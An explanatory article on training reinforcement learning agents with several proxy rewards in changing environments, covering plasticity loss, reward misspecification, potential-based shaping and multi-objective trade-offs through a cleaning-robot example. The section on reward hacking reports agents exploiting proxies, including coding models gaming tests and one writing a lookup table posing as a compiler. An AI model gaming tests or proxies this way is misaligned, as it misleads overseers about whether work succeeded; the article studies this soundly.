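# Training reinforcement learning agents on several reward signals at once in changing environments

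## Reinforcement learning, reward and changing environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward signal after each action, and shifts over time towards actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, control robots and fine-tune language models, and each time a person has to decide what the reward should be.

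Suppose a company wants a robot to keep an office building clean. Nobody can write "clean, without getting in anyone's way" as a formula, so the engineers use three imperfect measures: floor area covered per hour, grams of dust in the bin, and complaints from tenants, which count against the robot. Each is a proxy, a reward signal that stands in for the real aim, and the three can reward different behavior. For example, the robot collects more dust by going over a filthy loading bay all day than by covering every corridor. The robot trains for some months and does well. Then builders move two walls, the lobby gets a carpet and the canteen closes. Does a robot that learned from all three measures cope better with the changed building, and explore it better, than a robot that learned from only one?

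### States, actions and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that never stop learning, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for moving between states, a reward function and a discount factor. A state s contains everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the robot, this is its position, its battery level and the rooms it has done. An action a is something the agent can do in that state. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the expected reward. A policy assigns a probability to each action available in each state.

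The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the next one is weighted by about 0.35.

The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. An agent with correct values for the best policy would only need to pick the action with the highest Q in each state. Q-learning is a way of estimating those values from experience. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it makes this correction:

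Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets measures how far off the old estimate was. If Q(s, a) is 4, the reward is 1, the best next value is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the term in brackets is 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5 and the new estimate is 4.15. The formula takes only one reward, r.

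An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate (exploitation) never finds out that it has underestimated another one, so it must sometimes try actions that look worse (exploration). The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. Designers usually start with ε near 1 and reduce it over time, because the agent needs to explore less as it learns. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) uses one such schedule, in which ε decays exponentially towards a small minimum over successive episodes.

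### What can change, and how

An environment is stationary if its dynamics and rewards stay the same, and non-stationary, or changing, if they shift while the agent is learning or in use. Khetarpal and colleagues' most general definition also allows the available actions and the agent's observations to vary with time. They distinguish changes caused by the agent's actions from changes that happen regardless of what it does.

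The dynamics change when the same action starts to have different results, as when carpet slows the robot's wheels. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose joints lose torque through wear. A common simulated test is Slippery Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to keep walking while the friction of the ground changes. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a new friction value between 0.02 and 2.00 every 2 million steps. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) uses the same range but changes the friction every 20 million steps, in runs of 400 million steps.

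The rewards change location when dirt that used to pile up in the canteen piles up in the lobby instead. The robot moves as before, but it earns less reward on its old route.

A change in the designer's aim is harder to handle. Suppose the tenants decide they would rather have quiet mornings than spotless floors. This changes the true objective, which is what the designer wants and the standard by which the agent is finally judged. But a robot whose reward depends only on dust receives the same rewards as before, so nothing in its experience reflects the change. If the robot also receives complaints as a signal, that signal might change.

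The reward can also depend on the agent's internal needs, such as the charge in its battery. Docking at the charger might earn a robot a reward of 5 when its battery is at 10% and nothing when it is full. The reward function is still formally fixed, provided the robot observes its battery level. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that if rewards or dynamics depend on time, adding time to the state gives a process with fixed rules. Adding a need to the state works the same way. If the state is the pair (position, charge), the reward for docking is a fixed function of that pair. The robot can then learn once to dock when it is near the charger with its battery at 10%, but not when the battery is full, and it doesn't have to relearn this as the charge changes.

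This holds only if the need follows fixed rules and the agent can observe it. A battery that wears out and drains faster each month breaks the first condition, because the dynamics change. If the charge is hidden, the same position and action can earn a reward of 5 one time and 0 another, so the reward does change from the agent's point of view. An agent that handles visible, fluctuating needs well may still fail when someone moves a wall.

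Changes also differ in speed. Khetarpal and colleagues describe gradual change by a speed limit. If f(i, t) is the reward or transition function at time t for input i, then

|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| < C |t − t′|

for some constant C. Under abrupt change f stays fixed for a while and then jumps. Some such assumption is necessary, they point out, because an environment that can change in any way at all offers no consistent signal to learn from. The speed matters in practice too. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents +1 for collecting green items and −1 for red ones, and then repeatedly swapped the two values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and learns only from data its latest policy has collected, kept up when each swap was spread over a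 million steps. It did worse when the swaps came at a stroke, a million steps apart.

Usually nobody tells the agent that its environment has changed, and detecting the change from the rewards is unreliable. In a traffic-light simulation by de la Rosa and colleagues, a statistical test on the stream of rewards detected a rise in traffic but missed a later fall, because the rewards after the fall lay within the range the agent had already seen.

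### Why a trained agent adapts badly

Part of the trouble is that the agent has almost stopped exploring. If ε has shrunk to 0.01 and there are four actions, the agent tries a particular non-favoured action about once in every 400 visits to a given state. If a short cut opens while the old route still works, nothing prompts the agent to leave the old route, so it will take a very long time to find the short cut.

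De la Rosa and colleagues measured the effect on a 9 × 9 grid where the goal swapped between opposite corners every 300 episodes. Plain Q-learning with decaying exploration took an average of 256 episodes to settle after the first swap and failed to settle within 300 episodes after each later one. Their adaptive agent, which restarted exploration when it detected a change and raised its learning rate when its predictions were far off, took 136, 175 and 168 episodes after successive swaps. Because the agent adapted both exploration and learning rate, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. It does show that plain Q-learning with decaying exploration can perform badly even on a small problem.

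Old data cause a different problem. Many agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, which is efficient only while that experience still matches the environment. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the friction of a robot car's rear tyres, and suggests that an algorithm still training on the old data might keep taking corners too fast. The paper did not measure this effect, but it is plausible, and Steinparz and colleagues found evidence consistent with it. The deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, failed under every schedule of reward swaps they tried. It recovered from abrupt swaps a million steps apart once they gave it a smaller buffer and restarted its exploration at each swap, but both fixes relied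 on knowing when the swaps would happen.

The agent's neural network may also have lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by giving the network a small test task and a fixed number T of training steps:

plasticity = (loss before − loss after T steps) / loss before

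A network that reduces its loss (its error on the task) from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8, while one that can no longer learn scores about 0.

The loss of plasticity can be drastic. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network on images of handwritten digits, with a new set of random labels for each task. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to the level of random guessing after 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 0.02, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. This is supervised learning, with no agent and no reward, so the figures don't carry over to the cleaning robot, though the direction of the effect probably does. Akgül and colleagues report that PPO lost its ability to adapt after a million steps on a simulated control task whose dynamics kept changing, and so did a variant that other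 researchers had designed to prevent this.

A robot may lose plasticity even before the builders arrive. In a fixed building, the data still shift as the policy improves, and so do the targets of the Q-update, since the agent computes them from its own estimates. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) traces plasticity loss to these two shifts, which shrink the gradients that drive each adjustment and leave the network with fewer independent directions in which it can adjust. Bordne and Biedenkapp, who studied noisy rather than changing environments, found that periodically resetting the network helped on their two harder tasks. In the most difficult settings, though, agents failed mainly because of runaway Q-values rather than a gradual decline in plasticity.

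### Measuring success

The basic measure is return on the true objective. We can't compare the two cleaning robots by their proxy returns, because a sum of area, dust and complaints is not on the same scale as dust alone, and because either robot might increase its proxy return without cleaning better. In a simulation, the experimenter can compute the true objective and hide it from the agent, but in a real building someone has to inspect the cleaning in person.

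Regret compares the agent with the best policy at each moment:

Regret(T) = Σₜ (ρ*ₜ − ρₜ), summed over steps 1 to T

Here ρ*ₜ is the average reward per step that the best policy for the environment at time t would earn on the true objective, and ρₜ is what the agent earns. Two agents that face the same sequence of changes have the same ρ* at every step, so regret ranks them exactly as total return does. Regret is more useful when the environments differ, because 8 units an hour is excellent where the best policy earns 8.5 but poor where it earns 20.

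Recovery time is the number of steps an agent needs after a change to regain a stated level of performance. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) set this level at 0.9 times the average best success rate of agents that learn the task from scratch. They count the steps an agent takes to reach it after returning to a task. An agent that never reaches the level has no recovery time, and an average over only the successful runs would hide such failures.

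These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the best policy in the changed building earns 10 units an hour on the true objective, and an agent counts as recovered when it earns at least 9. Agent A keeps its old routine, which still works tolerably, and improves late. Agent B drops its old routine at once and explores.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early phase | 8 an hour for 600 hours | 2 an hour for 200 hours |
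| Late phase | 9.5 an hour for 400 hours | 9.5 an hour for 800 hours |
| Average return over 1,000 hours | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Regret | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Recovery time | 600 hours | 200 hours |

Agent A has the higher average return, and agent B recovers three times as fast. On these numbers the company should prefer A, but A leads because its old routine happened to still suit the new building. If the next change leaves A earning nothing for 600 hours, A's total drops from 8,600 to 3,800, while B, exploring as before, still collects 8,000. Recovery time also has a weakness as a measure, because it depends on the threshold. If the threshold is lowered from 9 to 8, A recovers instantly while B still takes 200 hours.

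Lillo and Cheney's results include a mild real example of success rate and recovery time ranking agents differently. They trained agents on a sequence of grid-world tasks that later repeated. An agent that kept adjusting a single policy had an average success rate of 0.588 and took 6.55 million steps to recover. One that stored a separate policy for each task and reused it when the task returned had a lower success rate, 0.525, but recovered faster, in 5.49 million steps. The 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs overlap on both measures, so the difference in ranking could be due to chance. Lillo and Cheney's own method, which keeps an archive of varied policies for each task, did better than both, with a success rate of 0.706 and recovery in 3.35 million steps.

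## What makes a reward a proxy, and what makes proxies inconsistent

A reward signal is a proxy when it stands in for the designer's true objective, so the same quantity can be the objective in one project and a proxy in another. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained an agent to dose insulin for a simulated patient, with the patient's expected costs as the true objective and a measure of health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same task but roughly swapped the roles, with the patient's health as the true objective and a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin.

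A signal can fall short of the aim in several ways. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes proxies that leave out some of what matters, such as the cleaning robot's dust measure, which ignores noise. Others include everything that matters but weight it too simply. Still others measure something that tends to go along with the aim, as complaints go along with dirty floors. Pan and colleagues add proxies that measure the right thing over too small an area, such as a dust sensor that works only in the corridors.

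A proxy is misspecified if it ranks some of the agent's possible policies differently from the true objective. A tie in one ranking and a strict preference in the other count as different. Two proxies are inconsistent if their rankings of at least two policies differ. Misspecification can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent gains proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective.

### Three policies and four proxies

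Suppose the robot has only three policies. Policy a is to clean the whole building, including the loading bay. Policy b is to clean only the corridors, and policy c is to clean the loading bay all day. Their returns on the true objective are 3, 2 and 1. The company is considering four proxies, and training always finds the policy with the highest proxy return.

| Signal | a | b | c | Robot's choice | Choice once a is impossible |
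| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True objective | 3 | 2 | 1 | a | b |
| Inspector's score | 30 | 20 | 10 | a | b |
| Dust collected | 3 | 1 | 2 | a | c |
| Absence of complaints | 2 | 3 | 1 | b | b |
| Battery charge left | 1 | 2 | 3 | c | c |

Ranking the policies by the inspector's score keeps the whole order. Ranking them by dust keeps only the best policy in its place, because the loading bay yields more dust than the corridors. Ranking by complaints puts b first, because a robot that goes everywhere disturbs more people. Ranking by battery charge reverses the order, because the robot saves the most energy by hardly going anywhere.

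A robot trained on the dust proxy and one trained on the inspector's score both settle on policy a, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. The proxy ranks b and c in the wrong order, but this makes no difference while a is available, and the company could run the robot for years without noticing.

Then the builders put up a wall between the loading bay and the corridors. No round can include both, so policy a is now impossible, but the returns of b and c stay the same. The robot trained on dust moves to the loading bay and earns 1 on the true objective, when it could have earned 2. The proxy hasn't changed, but training had tested it only on the comparisons that determined which policy the robot ended up with, and the wall means that a different comparison now determines this.

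A change can also hide an error. The robot trained on complaints did worse than the robot trained on dust before the wall went up (2 against 3) but better afterwards (2 against 1). So the company can't tell which proxy will work better after the change just from results before it.

The inspector's score ranks all the policies correctly, so it still ranks the remaining ones correctly whichever policies the builders rule out. But a change to the environment can also alter the policies' returns, as when carpet slows the robot. The score then stays correct only if it still tracks the true objective on carpet.

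The proxies also disagree with each other. Dust ranks a above b and c above b, while complaints rank b above both. Where two proxies put a pair of policies in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about that pair. Here dust is right about a and b, and complaints are right about b and c, but the company can't tell this from the proxies alone. (Inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward as evidence about the aim, starts from this kind of uncertainty.)

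Dust and battery charge both rank c above b and both are wrong, so their agreement proves little. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) train agents on a proxy together with occasional human corrections, expecting the two to err in different situations and so correct each other. This expectation matters because two signals that err in the same situations would agree, and neither would correct the other.

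### Hackable pairs of rewards

A real agent has far more than three policies, partly because it can randomise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise over such large sets. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R₁, and J₂(π) for its expected return under R₂. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

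J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the proxy, an agent that switches from π′ to π gains proxy return and loses true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their example is also a cleaning robot. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

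The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also choose to clean a room on some days and not others. Cleaning only the attic, every other day, earns 0.5 a day in both proxy and true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 in proxy reward but 1 in true reward, so the proxy favors the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. A stationary stochastic policy chooses actions with fixed probabilities in each state, and a reward is non-trivial if it does not give every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract leaves out the case of identical rankings and states that one of the rewards must be constant.) The same result holds for the set of policies close to the best one and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

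A proxy can rank individual policies correctly and still misrank a random mixture of them. Suppose policies a, b and c return 3, 2 and 1 on the true objective and 30, 12 and 10 on the proxy. If the robot tosses a weighted coin at the start and follows a with probability λ and c otherwise, its expected return is 1 + 2λ on the true objective and 10 + 20λ on the proxy. This mixture matches b at λ = 0.5 on the true objective but at λ = 0.1 on the proxy, so for any λ between those values it returns more than b on the proxy and less on the true objective. At λ = 0.3, for example, the mixture returns 16 on the proxy, compared with 12 for b, but 1.6 on the true objective, compared with 2 for b.

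The inspector's score passes this test because it places b at λ = 0.5 too. Skalse and colleagues use the argument for agents that can remember the coin toss. For stationary policies, they need a different proof, which relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state.

A designer therefore can't get a fully safe proxy by leaving details out. The theorem also applies to two proxies, because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. Any two non-trivial proxies that don't rank all stochastic policies identically must rank some pair in opposite orders. So a company that adds a second measure will get inconsistent proxies unless the new measure ranks all policies as the old one did. Because inconsistency is normal, the useful questions are how large the disagreements are and whether the agent will ever reach the policies they concern.

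The result is weaker for finite sets of policies, where Skalse and colleagues found that every reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Without this condition, the theorem fails for two policies, because any non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way as the reward or reverses them, which makes it hackable.

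The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair counts as hackable even if the only problem is a policy with high true return and low proxy return that no training run would find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem shows that hacking is possible for nearly every proxy, but not that it is likely or severe.

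### Proxies that hold only for familiar behavior

Reward hacking lowers the true objective, but whether maximising a proxy does so can depend on the starting point, as an example from Neth shows. Suppose the true objective is x + y, limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither x nor y can be negative, and the proxy counts only x. Maximising the proxy drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25. This lowers the true objective from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point was x = y = 3, but raises it slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if the starting point was x = y = 2.

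Laidlaw and colleagues define both proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the task. R̃ is a proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes the negative of the true reward, which would make any agent do badly but was never a reasonable stand-in, so nobody would say that the agent had hacked it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for R̃ earns less true reward than the base policy.

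In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers, and the true objective is to keep commutes short. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, with ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. An agent that maximises average speed learns to park its cars on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then flows freely, but the people behind the parked cars never finish their commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation gave no information about what would happen if they did. Under the definition, a proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations the base policy doesn't reach.

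*Correlated Proxies* includes a bound on the damage:

[J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The first term on the right is the same improvement measured on the proxy. χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's, and is 0 if they are the same. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

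This suggests rewarding the agent for proxy return while penalising it for departing from the base policy. In all five tasks Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the agent hacked the proxy when there was no penalty. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380 in the traffic task, and from −72,600 to −599,000 in the insulin task. A χ² penalty on differences from the base policy's visits to states and actions raised it to −1,150 in the traffic task and −47,600 in the insulin task, close to what agents trained on the true reward achieved. The gain was small in a simulated pandemic, where the best penalised policy scored −10.24, against −12.26 for the base policy and −2.65 for training on the true reward. The penalised results are for the best penalty strength tried, which a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify this way.

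The correlation is specific to one policy in one building, so it may not hold after the environment changes. If the corridors get carpet, for example, the robot encounters different situations even on the same cleaning round. After the change, the robot also has to explore where the base policy didn't go. A strong penalty protects the robot from errors in its proxy by discouraging the exploration the robot needs to adapt.

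### Reward hacking in experiments

In the early 2020s the evidence came mostly from simulated control tasks and games. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxies for four tasks (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents of different sizes on each. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward dropped as agents got larger, and for four of those five it dropped sharply past some threshold of size. In a version of the traffic task with an on-ramp, small networks let the car merge and larger ones kept it parked.

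The kind of error seems to have mattered. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights lowered true reward, compared with three of the four that measured a different quantity and the single one that covered too small an area. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that misspecification often does no harm. In most of the environments tested, agents hacked the proxy even though it had a strong positive correlation with true reward.

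Recent measurements mostly concern language models that write code or use software tools, where the usual proxy is automated tests. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 by 2025. Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, and the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

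Thaman's most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one trained mainly on worked examples used exploits in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits. Models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to get the answers without working them out, mostly on the hardest tasks.

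*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. The agent could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. The paper measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs.

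Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, though no model's gap fell to zero. This does not necessarily contradict the trend that Pan and colleagues found, because they measured something different. They observed the true reward falling as agents got larger, while a gap in SpecBench shows only that true performance lags behind the proxy. A weak model can have a gap without exploiting the proxy, because it fails to make its features work together, so part of the improvement in stronger models may come from greater competence.

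There is a theoretical case that reward hacking will become more dangerous as agents become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes most known examples as benign, but proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy for outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Neither the proof nor the coding benchmarks show whether real systems meet these conditions.

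### Signals that differ but agree on the best policy

Two signals can differ at almost every step and still rank all policies alike. The standard example is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0 in a far corridor and 5 near the charger, and γ is 0.9. The robot gets 4.5 for moving from the corridor to the area near the charger, and −5 for moving back. The −5 arrives one step later, so it is discounted to −4.5, and pacing back and forth earns nothing overall. If the designer had instead given the robot 4.5 for every approach and no penalty for moving back, it could have collected reward forever by pacing.

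A robot that goes to the charger and stays there gets rewards of 4.5, then 4, then −1 at every later step. Its discounted return is 4.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = 0, the same as for pacing or never leaving the corridor.

The total is the same for every policy because the terms cancel in pairs. Over T steps,

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summed over t = 0 to T − 1

As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes as T grows, provided the potential is bounded. Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the policy has no influence on that. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the result for a whole policy:

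J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(S₀)]

If the starting state has potential 5, shaping changes true returns of 3, 2 and 1 to −2, −3 and −4. It subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so it preserves the full order of policies and not just the best one, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The optimal action values change from Q*(s, a) to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

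*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the guarantee only for tasks that go on forever or end in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. If the designer instead cuts the run off when the robot docks, the robot never receives the later −1s. Docking then earns an extra 8.1, which could change which policy is best.

Shaping is unusually robust to change because the proof makes no assumption about the dynamics. After the builders move a wall, the potential may steer the robot towards a blocked corridor and slow its learning, but the shaped reward still has the same best policy as the original. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a term that depends only on the transition is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, whatever the dynamics and original reward, only if it has the potential form,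 apart from a positive rescaling of the reward.

Shaping can still affect what the agent does while it learns. If we substitute the shifted values into the Q-learning formula, the potentials cancel and the correction is the same as before. Given the same experience, a Q-learner that starts with all values at zero and receives the shaped reward therefore ranks actions exactly like one that starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) and receives the original reward. So an agent exploring differently under two signals doesn't prove that the signals are inconsistent.

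### Noise, scale and competing needs

Noise can look like inconsistency. Suppose two dust sensors each make random errors that average zero whatever the robot does. On a given day, one sensor's readings may rank policy b higher and the other's policy c, but rankings use expected returns, which agree, so the disagreement disappears with enough days of data. More data won't resolve the disagreement between the dust and complaint rewards. If a sensor reads too high only on carpet, its error depends on where the robot goes and doesn't average out between policies, so that sensor is potentially misspecified.

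A difference of scale isn't a disagreement either. An agent trained on the inspector's score alone should end up with the same best policy as an agent trained on the true objective, although one set of returns is ten times the other. Scale matters when a designer adds signals together. Dust (3, 1, 2) plus complaints (2, 3, 1) gives (5, 4, 3), which happens to be the correct order even though each proxy's own order is wrong. If the company records dust in units a tenth of the size, the sum becomes (30, 10, 20) + (2, 3, 1) = (32, 13, 21), and c is again ahead of b, although neither proxy's ranking has changed.

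The remaining case is conflict between needs that are each real. Suppose the company wants clean floors and also wants a low electricity bill for its own sake. Battery charge, with returns (1, 2, 3), is then a correct measure of something the company cares about. It still conflicts with the inspector's score, but neither signal is wrong, and the company has to decide how much cleaning to give up for how much electricity. (Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with such decisions by way of the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one reward without losing on another.)

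You can't tell from the returns alone which kind of conflict it is, because they are (30, 20, 10) and (1, 2, 3) either way. The difference is that if the company could measure cleanliness perfectly, it could drop dust as a measure and lose nothing, but it would still care about the bill.

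## How several proxies for one aim differ from several objectives

The same algorithm can process two signals whether they are separate objectives, like clean floors and a low electricity bill, or two proxies for one aim, like dust and complaints. The difference matters when someone decides which policy is best.

### The Pareto front and what weights miss

Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats each signal as something the user wants for its own sake. Its standard model, the multi-objective Markov decision process, has the same states, actions, dynamics and discount factor as the ordinary process, but its reward r(s, a) is a vector with one number for each objective. The expected return of a policy is therefore a vector too:

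v(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Returns of (10, 6) dominate (8, 6), but neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) dominates the other. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines the Pareto front as the set of returns that no other policy's returns dominate. To choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the user needs a utility function u, which turns a vector of returns into one number.

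The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, with weights that add up to 1. It turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, because the agent can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and learn from the sum as usual. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) concludes that in theory a weighted sum gains nothing over a single reward function.

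A weighted sum can also miss good trade-offs. Suppose the building has two floors with a different tenant on each, and the two signals measure how clean each floor is. The robot can spend the day upstairs, with returns of (10, 0), or downstairs, with returns of (0, 10). If it cleans both floors, it loses time in the lift and gets (4, 4). All three policies are on the Pareto front. With weight w on the upper floor and 1 − w on the lower, they score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so the third policy never scores highest.

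The point (4, 4) lies below the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10), in a concave region of the front. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, describe the inability to find deterministic policies in such regions as a fundamental disadvantage of weighted sums. If the company cares about whichever tenant gets the worse service, its utility is the smaller of the two returns. The three policies then have utilities of 0, 0 and 4, so the best policy is the one with returns (4, 4), which no weighted sum would find.

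The company can get round this by letting the robot randomise. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose a floor has average returns of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) for both tenants. Whether the company should prefer the coin toss depends on when it applies the utility function, a distinction that Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) discuss in *It's a matter of timescale*. If tenants judge the cleaning by its long-run average, the company should average the returns first and then take the smaller one, which gives 5 for the coin toss. If they judge each day separately, it should take the smaller return each day and then average. The coin toss then gives 0, because one floor stays dirty every day, so (4, 4) is best.

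Both timings can matter in the same problem. Mertens and colleagues give the example of workers who handle toxic substances, who can be harmed by one large dose, a high total over a month, or a high average over many months. With a weighted sum, the timing doesn't affect which policy is best.

A non-linear utility function, such as the smaller of two returns, also affects what the agent has to remember. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and then chooses which of the two to add. An agent that remembers what it received can choose the other one and finish with (4, 4) every time, for a utility of 4, while an agent that sees only its current state chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. The agent therefore needs its reward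 signals even after it has stopped learning, which could be a problem for a robot trained with laboratory sensors that are missing from the building where it is deployed. A learned model of the rewards can replace the sensors, but in this example it would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent still wouldn't know which one it had received.

### The same numbers as two guesses at one aim

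Now suppose an important client is visiting one floor, and the company cares only about that floor. Its two booking systems list different floors. Exactly one system is right, and the company thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The robot's policies and their returns are the same as before, but only one of each policy's two returns is the true return.

| Policy | Returns | Utility if both floors matter and tenants judge each day | Expected true return if one floor matters |
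| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upstairs only | (10, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Downstairs only | (0, 10) | 0 | 5 |
| Both floors | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Cleaning both floors, previously the best policy, is now the worst unless the company is averse to risk. It guarantees a return of 4, while cleaning one floor gives an even chance of 10 or 0. If the company values a return of x at √x, the gamble is worth about 1.58 on average and the guaranteed return is worth 2, so the company should have the robot clean both.

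For a single visit, tossing a coin is as risky as picking a floor. But if the client visits the same floor every day for a month and the robot tosses a coin each morning, its average true return will be close to 5 whichever booking system is right. A company that cares about the monthly average can therefore avoid most of the risk without settling for a return of 4.

The company might trust one booking system more than the other. If the system that names the upper floor is right with probability p, the expected true returns are 10p, 10(1 − p) and 4. These are the weighted-sum scores with p in place of w, so (4, 4) never has the highest value here either. That is the correct result for a company that isn't averse to risk, because the weighted sum's failure to find (4, 4) is a fault only if both floors matter.

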